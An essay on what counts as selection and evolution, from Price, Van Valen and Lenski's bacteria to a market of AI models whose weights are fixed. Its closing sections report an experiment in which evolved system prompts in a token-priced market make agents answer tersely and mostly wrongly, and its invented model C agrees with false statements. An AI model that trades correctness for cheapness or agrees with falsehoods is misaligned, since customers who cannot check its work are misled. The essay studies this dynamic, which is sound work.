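George Price wanted one definition that would cover every kind of selection. He wrote it around 1971 in a manuscript called *The Nature of Selection*, which was published in 1995, twenty years after his death. *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995) quotes the manuscript's opening, which gives examples from outside biology. When a chemist recrystallises a substance, impure crystals dissolve and well-formed ones grow. Archaeologists find a great deal of stone and pottery because these materials last. Firms and products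 rise and fall. Price compared the study of selection to communication theory before Claude Shannon published its mathematics in 1948. Shannon's definition of information ignored what messages mean, and Price thought a theory of selection needed a definition that ignored preferences and decisions.

His definition compares an earlier set of things with a later one. Each member of the earlier set has a counterpart in the later set, though the counterpart may be empty. The counterpart may be made of the same material as the original, descend directly from it, contain copies of it or have some other special close relation to it. Selection on a property, such as size, means producing the later set so that the amount of each thing, or the ratio by which it grew, is non-randomly related to that property.

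Someone who picks the ripe tomatoes out of a crate performs selection in this sense. Each ripe tomato is its own counterpart, and the unripe ones have none. Finches also undergo selection if birds with deep beaks leave more young, although each bird's counterpart is then its offspring. Price required only a non-random relation, not reproduction, death or anything new. His definition therefore also covers traits that merely accompany the cause of success, like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy.

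### Subset and generative selection

In 2006 the economists Hodgson and Knudsen distinguished two forms of selection within Price's definition. In *subset selection*, a population's interaction with its environment eliminates some kinds of members more than others. Their first example is a wolverine hunting reindeer. Suppose ten reindeer have top speeds of 51, 52 and so on up to 60 kilometres an hour, and the wolverine kills the three slowest. The average rises from 55.5 to 57, although no reindeer runs faster than before. An avalanche could also kill three reindeer, but it might bury them at random or happen to bury the fastest.

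Bankruptcy filters firms in the same way. If five firms have 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 layers of management and the two with the most layers go bankrupt, the average falls from 6 to 4 without any firm reorganising. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that managers' own decisions often lead to bankruptcy, so subset selection can involve deliberate choices even if nobody chose the overall result. Subset selection also requires the firms' traits to be fairly stable. If every firm cut layers of management as soon as sales fell, the average would fall because the firms themselves had changed.

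Each round of subset selection leaves fewer members. Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that, unless something else supplies new variation, repeated rounds eventually leave one member or none, and the process stops. Selection on a particular trait can stop earlier. Once all the surviving reindeer run equally fast, further kills by the wolverine cannot change their average speed.

In *generative selection*, the members reproduce at different rates, and reproduction creates new variation. The surviving reindeer breed, and some of their calves may outrun every animal in the original herd because of mutation and the mixing of their parents' genes. The next round of selection then has new variation to act on, so in principle the process can continue indefinitely.

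Neither form of selection guarantees improvement. Selection would also occur if a predator caught the fastest reindeer or a dictator closed the most efficient firms. Generative selection can also get stuck on a poor result, for example when people keep using an inferior standard because everyone else does.

### Survival without reproduction

In 1989 the palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen gave an example that involves no living things. Granite consists mostly of feldspar and quartz, with some mica. As it weathers, the feldspar and mica turn into clay, while the quartz grains hardly change. Streams carry the quartz to the shore, which is how most beaches form. Suppose a piece of granite contains 60 grains of feldspar, 30 of quartz and 10 of mica, and weathering leaves all the quartz but only 6 grains of feldspar and 1 of mica. Quartz then rises from 30 to 81 percent of the grains, although no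 new quartz has formed.

Van Valen called this "a common sort of evolution by natural selection", in a passage reproduced by the blog post *Van Valen on Darwinian physics* (2016). He also called it creative, because it makes a beach, though he accepted that the lack of reproduction limits what such a process can do. I think "creative" is fair for the beach, which has features that no grain has, such as a slope, but not for the grains, since none of them resists weathering better than the quartz in the original rock. Markets can change in a similar way. If C drove out A and B, any mistake that C tends to make would affect every chatbot user at once, which would be a new feature of the market even though no model had gained a new trait.

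The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, uses the granite to argue that natural selection does not require reproduction. He simulated a population of "survivors", which can only persist or die. It began with 5,000 individuals, each with a fixed chance of surviving a round, drawn at random between 0 and 99 percent. These rules lead to the following averages:

| Rounds completed | Expected number left | Average chance of surviving the next round |
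|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 411 | 91% |
| 100 | 18 | 98% |
| 400 | Fewer than 1 | 99%, if any remain |

The remaining individuals are hardier on average as the rounds go by, but none can exceed the original maximum of 99 percent, and eventually they all die.

Bourrat then let one individual have offspring. When the offspring inherited nothing, not even the ability to reproduce, the population still died out, but it took longer. The population could maintain its size only when offspring inherited the ability to reproduce. He argues that reproduction and heredity could have arisen as adaptations among survivors that mutate. He also allows that a complex adaptation could appear without reproduction, given extraordinary luck or an enormous population. But this also requires mutations, which the grains of quartz do not have.

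Living things can also succeed without reproducing. The quaking aspen spreads by sending up new trunks from its roots, so what looks like a forest may be a single organism. Some groves live for thousands of years, and the largest may cover more than 100 acres. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argues that such a grove succeeds by persisting, so biologists should count persistence as a form of evolutionary success.

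Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, agrees that selection can occur without parents and offspring but argues that Bouchard has trouble explaining how useful traits arise. Bouchard can explain why some groves outlast others, but a population whose members only persist will probably die out before any of them accumulates many useful mutations. Papale proposes two grades of natural selection. The minimal grade requires variation that affects fitness and some form of inheritance in the population as a whole, which he calls memory. The full grade, which can produce adaptations, also requires the population to regenerate.

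In *Making the most of clade selection*, the biologist W. Ford Doolittle (2016) extends the argument to clades, each of which consists of an ancestral species and all its descendants. A clade cannot reproduce, because any species that descends from it is by definition part of it. But it can grow or die out, and a clade with many widely scattered species is more likely to have at least one survive a catastrophe. Doolittle considers it "a matter of choice" whether this counts as evolution by natural selection.

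He also asks what reproduction contributes to ordinary selection. It lets one type take limited resources from another, and it lets fast breeders outnumber slow ones even when there is plenty for all. It also refills the population after each round of selection, so there are many individuals in which the next useful mutation could occur. In one experiment, researchers exposed bacteria to increasingly strong doses of an antibiotic. The few cells that survived one dose had to multiply before a mutant that could survive the next was likely to appear. Doolittle argues that a clade can get the same benefit by adding species, since more species means more chances for a useful change.

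### An AI model that gains servers

Granite changes by losing grains, and Bourrat's example changes through deaths, but an AI model can gain share without any losses. Suppose the three invented models each run on 1,000 equally busy servers, and C's owner then adds 6,000 servers to meet new demand. The average rate of agreement with false statements rises from 23 to 34 percent, even though A and B have as much traffic as before and every added copy of C is exact.

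Price's definition easily covers this case, as long as the growth was not due to chance. Each model's counterpart is the same model in the same or a larger amount. The growth ratios are 1, 1 and 7, and the model with the highest agreement rate grew most.

Hodgson and Knudsen's categories are harder to apply. Nothing was eliminated, so C's growth does not meet their definition of subset selection. Copying a weight file meets their three conditions for replication: the original helps to cause the copy, the copy resembles it and can itself be copied, and the information behind the resemblance comes from the original. But generative selection also requires replication to produce new variation, which exact copying does not. Taken literally, then, neither definition covers C's growth. Hodgson and Knudsen acknowledged that many cases of subset selection involve no extinction, and left them for later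 work. This suggests that they would put C's growth under subset selection, although they did not discuss AI.

The answer also depends on what counts as a member of the set. If the members are models, the same three are present before and after. If the members are copies running on servers, 6,000 of them are new, and the process looks like generative selection with perfect copying. I think it is better to count models, because the copies are interchangeable and adding more of them does not add new behaviours. Subset selection in this wider sense includes any process that keeps, adds copies of or removes members of an existing set without adding new types.

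On this reading, subset selection need not shrink the set, but its effect still diminishes over time. If C keeps growing, A and B may keep all their servers and still have almost no effect on the average.

It is also unclear whether C reproduces. A company can load every server from one stored master file, so that no running copy is the parent of another. If one copy becomes corrupted, the fault stays on that machine, whereas a mutation in a bacterium passes to its daughter cells. *Populations without Reproduction* (2022) argues that lineages of parents and offspring are not essential. It divides reproduction into multiplication and inheritance, and argues that other processes can fill both roles in a population. A master file and a company that copies it seem to do this.

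The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In biological evolution, successful variants spread by reproducing. In trial-and-error learning, the brain registers the reward for a successful action and produces similar actions later, so the action does not reproduce itself. C's owner acts like the brain, noticing the demand and ordering more copies. By this measure, the spread of C is less Darwinian than the spread of a bacterium.

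Copying C takes customers from rivals or wins new ones, as reproduction would, but because the copies are exact, it doesn't help a better variant arise. Papale's condition of regeneration has the same limit here, since new servers can replenish the population indefinitely but can produce adaptations only if some copies differ from the original. Papale had living populations in mind, where mutations occur anyway.

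### Four uses of the word "evolution"

Writers on selection draw the boundary of evolution in different places. The table applies four possible boundaries to the three-model market.

| What evolution requires | Does the market evolve? | What this tells a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in frequencies | Yes | Shares have changed, but the next change could go either way |
| Lewontin's conditions | Yes | Faster-growing models will gain share while their advantage lasts |
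| Selection, with weak and full forms | Only weakly | Existing traits may spread or disappear, but complex new ones will not develop |
| A continuing supply of new variation | No | No new traits will appear until something supplies variation |

A record of changing frequencies does not show what will happen next, and the Price equation has a similar limitation. Frank explains that it gives the average trait after one step but not the covariance needed to calculate the next step, unless we add further assumptions. The replicator equation can be run forward because it assumes exact copying and specifies how fitness behaves.

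Lewontin's conditions allow a forecast, but they do not guarantee change. *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives a counterexample with two large and two small individuals. The large ones have more offspring, and offspring mostly resemble their parents, but one large parent has a small offspring, so the next generation again has two large and two small members. Imperfect inheritance has cancelled the effect of selection. This cannot happen in the three-model market, because every copy of C behaves like C.

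Samir Okasha calls selection among things that do not reproduce "weak", and finds it uninteresting because it cannot lead to adaptations. Godfrey-Smith thinks that applying Darwin's theory to such things is very artificial. Bourrat replies that a general account of natural selection should cover its simplest cases, however artificial they seem. He would call these cases evolution, because population geneticists usually use the word for changes in frequency due to selection, but he regards the question as mostly terminological. The AI market differs slightly from granite because C can multiply, unlike quartz, but it is still a marginal case because the copies never vary.

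Bourrat also reports that some people refuse to call differences in persistence "evolution". Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, finds it reasonable to reserve the word for populations with reproduction and inheritance. But he is interested in processes that continually generate variation, which he distinguishes from filtering a fixed population. A population of perfect copiers meets only the first criterion, because it reproduces without generating variation. An aspen grove may meet only the second, if it generates variation among its trunks without reproducing. Arthur argues that such a grove can adapt, whether or not biologists say it evolves.

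Godfrey-Smith's distinction between two kinds of explanation is more useful here than deciding whether to use the word "evolution". A *distribution explanation* accounts for how common the existing variants are, such as why C has 80 percent of the market. An *origin explanation* accounts for why a variant exists at all, such as why any model agrees with 40 percent of false statements. Competition among the three models can explain C's share, but to explain the 40 percent we have to look at how C's developer trained it. People can accept both explanations and still disagree about whether the market evolved.

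They can also agree to call something evolution and still make different predictions about it. For example, two flasks might each contain a fast-dividing and a slow-dividing strain of bacteria. The cells in one flask sometimes mutate, while those in the other always copy themselves perfectly. Both populations meet Lewontin's conditions, and the fast strain will initially take over in both. Only the flask with mutations could later contain a cell that digests a sugar neither original strain could use. We could not predict this difference just from knowing that both populations are evolving.

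By contrast, Van Valen called the weathering of granite evolution and others would not, but they could all predict the same sandy beach. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) similarly consider it irrelevant whether an explanation counts as Darwinian. Someone forecasting the AI market needs to know whether anyone will change a model or release another one, and calling the process "evolution" does not settle that.

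## Why lasting adaptation needs new variation

If nobody changes a model or releases another one, customers can keep choosing among the existing models, but more rounds of choosing will not produce anything new. The philosopher Karen Neander used a device called the *progressive sieve* to show why. As Arthur describes it, beads of different sizes fall through finer and finer meshes, much like the balls in Elliott Sober's toy.

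Suppose someone pours ten beads, measuring 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 millimetres, through three meshes that let through beads of up to 8, then 5, then 3 millimetres. The average size of the remaining beads falls from 5.5 millimetres to 4.5, then 3, then 2. The 3-millimetre mesh alone would leave the same three beads, even though the falling average looks like steady progress. Similarly, a buyer who screens 200 unchanging models for price in January, speed in February and honesty in March ends up with the same list as one who applies all three tests in one afternoon.

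The coarse meshes matter only if the beads can change. Suppose the smallest bead measures 6 millimetres and the meshes get finer by 1 millimetre at a time, from 8 down to 3. Beads that can't change all get stuck at or before the 5-millimetre mesh. But if the beads that pass each mesh leave offspring up to 1 millimetre larger or smaller, some of their descendants can get through even the 3-millimetre mesh. If that mesh came first, it would stop them all.

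### Neander's dispute with Sober

Neander was arguing against Sober, who in *The Nature of Selection* imagined a classroom that admits only children who read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any particular child can, which depends on the child's parents and earlier teachers. Sober argued that natural selection likewise explains why a population consists of long-necked giraffes, but not why any one giraffe has a long neck.

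Neander replied that selection also affects which new traits arise, because later mutations occur in the organisms that earlier selection made common. Suppose a useful organ needs two mutations, and the second occurs in one birth in a million. If ten animals in each generation are born with the first mutation, the two will occur together about once in 100,000 generations. If selection, without causing either mutation, has spread the first to ten million births a generation, they will occur together about ten times per generation.

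Sober accepted that adaptations arise through cumulative selection in this way. The remaining dispute was about the narrower question of whether selection explains why a particular organism has a trait rather than lacking it (Helgeson 2015, *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*).

Sober argued in 1995 that selection does not explain why an individual has the traits it has. His example starts with two asexual organisms. Organism 1 has trait b and organism 2 has trait B. Selection favours b, so organism 1 survives and produces organism 3, which also has b. If selection had favoured B, organism 2 would have survived instead and produced organism 4, and organism 3 would never have existed. Selection therefore explains why organism 3 exists rather than organism 4, but not why organism 3 has b.

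The argument assumes that 3 and 4 are different individuals. That seems obvious here, but the philosopher Mohan Matthen considered a sexual species in which the actual and the imagined offspring share one parent, and asked why they could not be the same individual. Helgeson answers that Sober's critics also need a rule for when two such organisms count as the same, and finds that they have not supplied one. We can say that a man who took the subway might have walked, because both versions of his day begin with the same man, but an organism born many generations after the two histories separate has no such shared past. Helgeson also suggests that, on a charitable reading, the critics' view does not contradict Sober's. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, attacks a different step, arguing that Sober's side relies on a flawed test of what counts as relevant to an explanation.

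This disagreement matters little for a market of frozen models. Neander's argument requires that the spread of one variant makes the next more likely to appear. If model C expands from 1,000 servers to 7,000, there are more copies, but none of them can change, so a new variant is no more likely to appear.

### How long a search takes

Arthur quantified the difference between cumulative selection and luck by adapting a model that Richard Dawkins used in 1986. The task is to start from random letters and reach a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, which has L = 23 letters from an alphabet of b = 26.

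One method picks all 23 letters afresh every turn. The other keeps correct letters and replaces each wrong letter at random with probability μ, so a wrong letter becomes right with probability p = μ/b per turn. Dawkins's version replaces every wrong letter every turn, so μ is 1 and p is 1/26.

| Method | Expected number of turns | Time for 23 letters at one turn a second |
|---|---|---|
| Pick every letter afresh | bᴸ | About 10²⁵ years |
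| Keep correct letters, which must come in a fixed order | L/p − (L − 1) | About 10 minutes |
| Keep correct letters, which can come in any order | About (ln L + 0.577)/p | About a minute and a half |

The first formula follows from the 26²³ possible strings, only one of which is right. In the fixed-order case, each letter takes 26 turns on average, which makes 598 turns for all 23. The formula then subtracts 22 because one turn can match more than one letter. When letters can be matched in any order, each turn can match any of the missing letters. If d letters are missing, the next match takes about 1/(dp) turns, and adding these waits for d = 1 up to L gives roughly the third formula.

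Doubling the phrase's length roughly doubles the time in the fixed-order case but squares the number of turns that pure guessing needs. Arthur uses this difference to define *cumulative selection* as a random search that builds an adaptation from small changes, in a time that grows no faster than some small power of the number of changes.

The fixed order represents the requirement that every intermediate form work. Arthur illustrates this with a word puzzle in which a player changes HEAD to TAIL one letter at a time, using only real words. One solution goes through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, which takes five changes although only four letters differ. In some puzzles no path exists, and cumulative selection would then get stuck. Arthur grants that evolution has no target phrase, but he fixes one to ask how long an observed complex trait would have taken to arise.

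### Why a large starting set helps so little

With N independent guessers, the expected number of turns falls from bᴸ to bᴸ/N, but the length of phrase they can find in a given number of turns grows only with the logarithm of N. One guesser making a billion tries can expect to find a phrase of about 6 letters, while a billion guessers making a billion tries each can expect to find one of about 12. Matching all 23 letters with a billion tries each would take about 3.5 × 10²³ guessers.

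Five hundred random strings, with no further tries, would be enough for fewer than two letters. Real AI models are much better than random strings because training built their abilities gradually. Arthur counts the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, as cumulative selection. Each step changes a network's weights slightly to reduce its errors on a random sample of the training data, starting from the weights the previous step produced.

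The comparison with cumulative selection is loose because a calculation of the error sets the direction of gradient descent's steps, even though random samples make them noisy. Arthur says that learning French is not cumulative selection, since nobody learns it by uttering random gibberish until French people reply. Gradient descent seems to lie somewhere between cumulative selection and learning French, and it stops when the developer freezes the weights. A fixed set of models can therefore contain very complex abilities that did not come from competition among the models.

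### Arthur's three conditions

Arthur proposes three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for cumulative selection. They apply to any entity with features that can change, whether or not it reproduces:

- The features vary randomly over time.
- Some states of the entity last longer than others.
- The rate of variation stays below an error threshold, above which the entity loses improvements faster than it can build on them.

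For the *Hamlet* phrase, with letters in any order, the threshold is a μ/((b − 1)(L − 1)) chance, or 1 in 550, of a correct letter changing each turn. At that rate, each letter is right about 96 percent of the time in the long run, and the whole phrase about a third of the time. If a correct letter changed once in 50 turns instead, each letter would still be right two thirds of the time, but the whole phrase would appear only about once in 11,000 turns.

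Lewontin's conditions are a special case in which the entity is a population and its features are the traits of its members. Heredity meets the third condition by keeping useful traits long enough for later changes to add to them.

The progressive sieve fails the first condition because a single bead does not vary, and the collection gains no random variation as it passes through the meshes. Arthur excludes Van Valen's weathering granite for the same reason. The three-model market also fails the first condition, although it easily meets the other two.

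### Selection on beans

The best biological analogy for a fixed set of models is an experiment that the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen published in 1903. He worked with beans that fertilise themselves, so all the descendants of one plant have nearly the same genes. He called such a family a pure line and obtained 19 from one commercial variety. The average bean weighed about 64 centigrams in the heaviest line and 35 in the lightest.

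Selecting heavier beans from the mixed beans gave heavier offspring on average, because it mostly meant choosing the heavier lines. Johannsen then selected within each line for six years, sowing light and heavy beans separately. In the sixth year, the light parents from the heaviest line averaged 56 centigrams and the heavy parents 81, but their offspring averaged 69 and 68. Beans within a line differed because of growing conditions, such as soil and their place in the pod, and they did not pass these differences on.

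Pure lines do not stay pure indefinitely. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* describes a selection experiment that began in 1993 with highly inbred maize. Within a few generations, selection produced populations with strikingly different flowering times from the original seed. Part of the response came from a large-effect mutation already present despite the inbreeding, and part probably came from a steady supply of new mutations. Selection also changed the respiration of canola within five generations, although the plants came from a stock bred to have two identical sets of chromosomes. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* attributes this change to new epimutations, which are heritable changes that do not alter the DNA sequence.

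Johannsen's beans might therefore have responded too, given more time or larger numbers. A frozen weight file has no such slow leak of variation.

### A century of selection on maize

In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, began to test whether breeding could change the composition of maize kernels. He bred four strains from a single variety, Burr's White, selecting one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. The breeders brought in no other maize. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports that they kept about one ear in five for most of the experiment.

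The starting population had 8 to 12 percent protein and 4 to 6 percent oil, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. After 100 generations, the high-protein strain had 32 percent protein and the low-protein strain 4 percent. The high-oil strain had 20 percent oil and the low-oil strain 1 percent. If the breeders had only made exact copies of the best original plants, protein could not have risen above about 12 percent.

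Recombination probably explains most of the gain. When maize plants mate, their offspring receive new combinations of existing gene variants. Dudley reports an estimate that about 69 genes separated the high-oil and low-oil strains by generation 90, and that the favourable variant of each had a frequency of only about 22 percent at the start. Each plant carries two copies of every gene, so it could have up to 138 favourable copies. If we treat the genes as independent, an average plant in 1896 had about 30, and even the best of a billion such plants would almost certainly have had fewer than half of the 138. The breeders could not have found a plant with most of the favourable variants in the original population, but repeated mating and selection could produce one.

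How much new mutations contributed is less certain. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil, each accounting for no more than 2 percent. It says the response drew on variants present at the start, "and perhaps subsequently others arising by mutation". Dudley finds the progress compatible with many favourable variants having been rare in 1896.

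However, the strains had become highly inbred by generation 70, which should have removed much of the original variation. Yet genetic variance in the high strains did not fall significantly between generations 69 and 98. New mutations would help explain this, but so might interactions between genes, which Dudley thinks may be important. A variant that has little effect in one combination of genes can have a large effect in another. Flour beetles provide clearer evidence for mutation. Over 130 generations of selection, their pupae kept getting heavier while genetic variance fell only slightly, and *Dearth of polymorphism* gives new mutations as the best explanation.

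Variation did not guarantee progress in every strain. The low-oil and low-protein strains stopped responding after generation 76. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes this to measurement limits in the low-oil strain, where oil was close to zero, and to physiological limits in the low-protein strain. The high-protein strain now seems to have stopped as well. In *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels*, Heller (2018) found no further response after 116 cycles, although the kernels varied as much as before. Some of that variation may not be heritable, or the genes that raise protein further may be harmful in other ways.

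### Lenski's bacteria

Maize began with many gene variants, which makes it hard to tell old variation from new. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that avoids this problem. He started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from essentially the same cell type. The bacteria do not exchange genes in the experiment, so nearly all useful variation has to come from new mutations.

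Each population lives in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day the researchers move one hundredth of the population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample. They can thaw these samples later and let old and new bacteria compete directly.

By 50,000 generations, the evolved bacteria grew on average about 70 percent faster than their ancestor when the two competed in the same flask. The gains came quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for this slowdown, one that levels off at a maximum fitness and one that keeps rising ever more slowly. The second fitted better, and when fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it accurately predicted the next 30,000. The populations showed no clear sign of reaching a ceiling after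 50,000 generations, though this does not prove that fitness can rise for ever.

Lenski's starting population had almost no variation for selection to act on, like a market with only one AI model. If mutations had stopped on the first day, the population would have adapted very little.

After about 31,000 generations, one population also evolved the ability to feed on the citrate in its flask, which *E. coli* normally cannot do when oxygen is present. A DNA duplication had put a copy of an existing citrate-transport gene next to a switch that is active in oxygen. When Lenski's group restarted the population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only in bacteria from later generations, so earlier mutations seem to have made it more likely. This fits Neander's account, in which changes that have already spread affect what can arise next.

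### New combinations of old parts

The citrate gene was an existing gene in a new position, and most of the variants in the Illinois maize were old too. Whether a population has new variation therefore depends on what we count as a variant. Sober (2000), in *Philosophy of Biology*, gives an example in which the frequencies of two gene variants, A and a, stay the same while the mix of genotypes changes. Of 400 individuals, 100 are AA, 200 are Aa and 100 are aa. They mate only with others of the same genotype, and each pair has two offspring. By the usual rules of inheritance, the next generation has 150 AA, 100 Aa and 150 aa, although half of all the gene copies are still A.

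Now suppose that all 400 individuals start out as Aa and mate with each other. The next generation has about 100 AA and 100 aa individuals, which are new types of organism even though they contain no new gene variants. If only AA individuals survive a drought, the variation that matters is in whole organisms rather than in gene variants.

The rule that an absent type stays absent applies to the things under selection if they copy themselves exactly. A fixed set of parts can still produce an enormous number of new combinations. With two variants of each of 69 genes, about 8 × 10³² different plants are possible. The best possible combination is still a limit, but it may be so far from the starting plants that a century of breeding does not reach it. AI models raise the same issue, because developers can combine fixed models with each other and with other software.

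The mix of types can itself be a new whole, even when no new type appears. Arthur argues that a population's sex ratio is subject to cumulative selection, because births and deaths make it vary and ratios near 50:50 last longer than others. His second example is a simulated planet with black and white daisies. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, white ones reflect it and cool the planet, and their proportions settle where the temperature suits both.

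By the same reasoning, the shares of three frozen models could count as a feature that cumulative selection acts on, if the shares fluctuate at random and some mixes last longer than others. This does not fit easily with Arthur's exclusion of the sieve. The difference seems to be that a sieve only removes beads, whereas shares can rise or fall around a stable mix.

A search over mixes of three models cannot achieve much, because there are only 5,151 possible mixes if each model's share is a whole percentage. Trying one mix a second would take less than an hour and a half. With 500 models there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ mixes, so competition could in principle find a division of work among them that nobody would find by luck. But each answer would still come from one of the original 500 models, behaving as it did when it was released.

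### What counts as open-ended

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated organisms, have tried since the 1990s to define what distinguishes life on Earth from simulations that soon stop producing anything new. They have not agreed on a single definition.

Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard proposed a measurable definition of unbounded evolution in 1998. They tracked how long each component of a system, such as a gene or a family of animals, stayed in use. By their definition, evolution is unbounded if new components keep establishing themselves and either the variety of components or the accumulated use per component keeps growing. They compared each simulation with a copy in which selection had no effect, to exclude components that persisted by chance. Fossil records of animal families passed their test, but the simulations they examined did not.

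Tim Taylor and colleagues, reporting on a 2015 workshop in York, distinguished the continued appearance of new adaptations from continued growth in complexity. One can occur without the other. In Lenski's experiment, fitness rose while the average genome became slightly shorter, and Arthur notes that cumulative selection favours complexity only where complex states last longer.

Alyssa Adams and colleagues defined unboundedness in 2017 without referring to adaptation. An isolated system with a finite number of states must eventually repeat itself. They call a part of a larger system unbounded if it goes longer without repeating than it could in isolation. Their separate test for innovation requires the part to follow a path through its states that it could never follow in isolation.

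Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) defined open-endedness in terms of an observer who watches a system produce a series of items, such as designs or programs. The series must be *novel*, meaning that an observer who stops learning finds later items harder and harder to predict. It must also be *learnable*, meaning that an observer who studies more of the series predicts later items better. Random noise is not learnable because studying it does not improve predictions.

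These proposals ask for different things to continue without limit:

| What must continue | Finite set of unchanging types | Lenski's bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Change that does not repeat | Possible | Yes, so far |
| New types that establish themselves | Impossible | Yes, so far |
| Rising fitness, with each type's fitness constant | Impossible beyond the best starting type | Yes, so far, though ever more slowly |
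| Growth in the complexity of the most complex type | Impossible | Not shown |
| A series of types that is both novel and learnable | Impossible | Plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it |

A fixed set can pass the first test because its shares can keep changing. Outside events may shift them, and even without such events, when four or more types affect each other's fitness, the replicator equation can produce chaotic paths that never exactly repeat. An endless succession of market leaders is therefore not evidence of open-ended adaptation.

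The other tests require something that was not on the starting list. The only way to avoid this requirement is to start with an infinite list, like the hypotheses in Shalizi's example.

Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, the answer is less obvious if the series consists of what the models write. Three frozen chatbots can produce new sentences indefinitely, but if each answer depends only on an unchanging mix of questions, the probabilities of those sentences stay the same. Next year's sentences are then no harder to predict than this year's, so the series fails the test for novelty. It could pass only if something outside the weights kept changing, such as the questions or a store of earlier answers that the chatbots can read.

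## New variation around models whose weights are fixed

Companies rarely deploy a frozen model alone. They write a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message, and often add software that lets the model search files or run programs. People can copy and alter these parts while the weights stay the same. They can also make new models from the weights without changing the original file. In both cases, new variation enters the market even though no existing model changes.

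### Twenty prompts on one model

In October 2026 Pilgrim and colleagues published an experiment in which only the system prompts could evolve. Each simulated market had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and the numbers changed between rounds.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer it submitted, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market.

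To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the rewriting model nor the agents had information about the market's rules or how any prompt had performed, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. The first 20 prompts were rewrites of one plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions.

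An agent in the accuracy market gained 100 from a right answer and lost a net 400 from a wrong one, so it broke even if it was right 80 percent of the time. In the token market, it broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The first prompts produced right answers only 37 percent of the time and used about 310 tokens per answer. At that rate of token use, an agent in the token market would go bankrupt in five rounds.

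A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round, agents using rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced two randomly chosen agents. This showed how rewriting alone would change the population. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Average of ten runs | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, round 1 | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Right answers, round 25 | 94% | 10% | 67% |
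| Tokens per answer, round 1 | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, round 25 | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding prompts with surviving descendants, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents descended from the leading founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although nothing there rewarded or punished it. Sonnet 4.6 multiplies large numbers much better when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations". In Sober's terms, the token market selected for short answers, and wrong answers became more common as a side effect.

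This could happen only because wrong answers earned payment in the token market. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents that perform poorly are less likely to succeed where customers check the work, but point out that in some fields customers cannot or do not check.

Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38 to 67 percent, which makes the rise in the accuracy market harder to interpret. The neutral condition's rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for twelve comparisons, but ten runs are too few to rule out a real effect. Rewriting may tend to make prompts more elaborate, in which case about half of the accuracy market's gain could have occurred without selection. The evidence for selection is that the accuracy market ended 27 percentage points above the neutral condition, a statistically significant difference. The evidence is stronger for the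 token market, where accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral condition.

### What exact copying would have shown

Pilgrim and colleagues tested rewriting with and without selection. They did not test selection with exact copying, in which each replacement would receive a survivor's prompt word for word. Their results therefore cannot separate the change due to sorting the 20 founding prompts from the change due to later rewrites.

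Very different sets of founding prompts can average 37 percent accuracy. If every founder were right 37 percent of the time, sorting them could not raise accuracy, and the whole rise to 94 percent would have to come from rewriting. But if seven founders were right 95 percent of the time and the other thirteen only 6 percent, the average would still be about 37 percent, and exact copies of the best seven could have raised it to 95 percent without any new prompts.

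In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from one founder. That founder's prompt may already have told the model to skip its working, or it may have been only a little shorter than the rest, with descendants that became terser step by step. The counts of surviving founders are consistent with either. The neutral condition also lost about two thirds of its founding lines, so the loss of founders is not in itself a sign of selection.

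Improvements had little time to build on one another in the accuracy market. On average, fewer than one agent went bankrupt per round, so a typical run added fewer than 20 new prompts to the original 20, compared with nearly 50 in the token market.

Pilgrim and colleagues have published their code and prompts, so someone could answer the question with fairly little computation by running each founding prompt on a few hundred problems and comparing the best of them with the final population. A version of the experiment with exact copying would show what sorting alone achieves under the same market rules.

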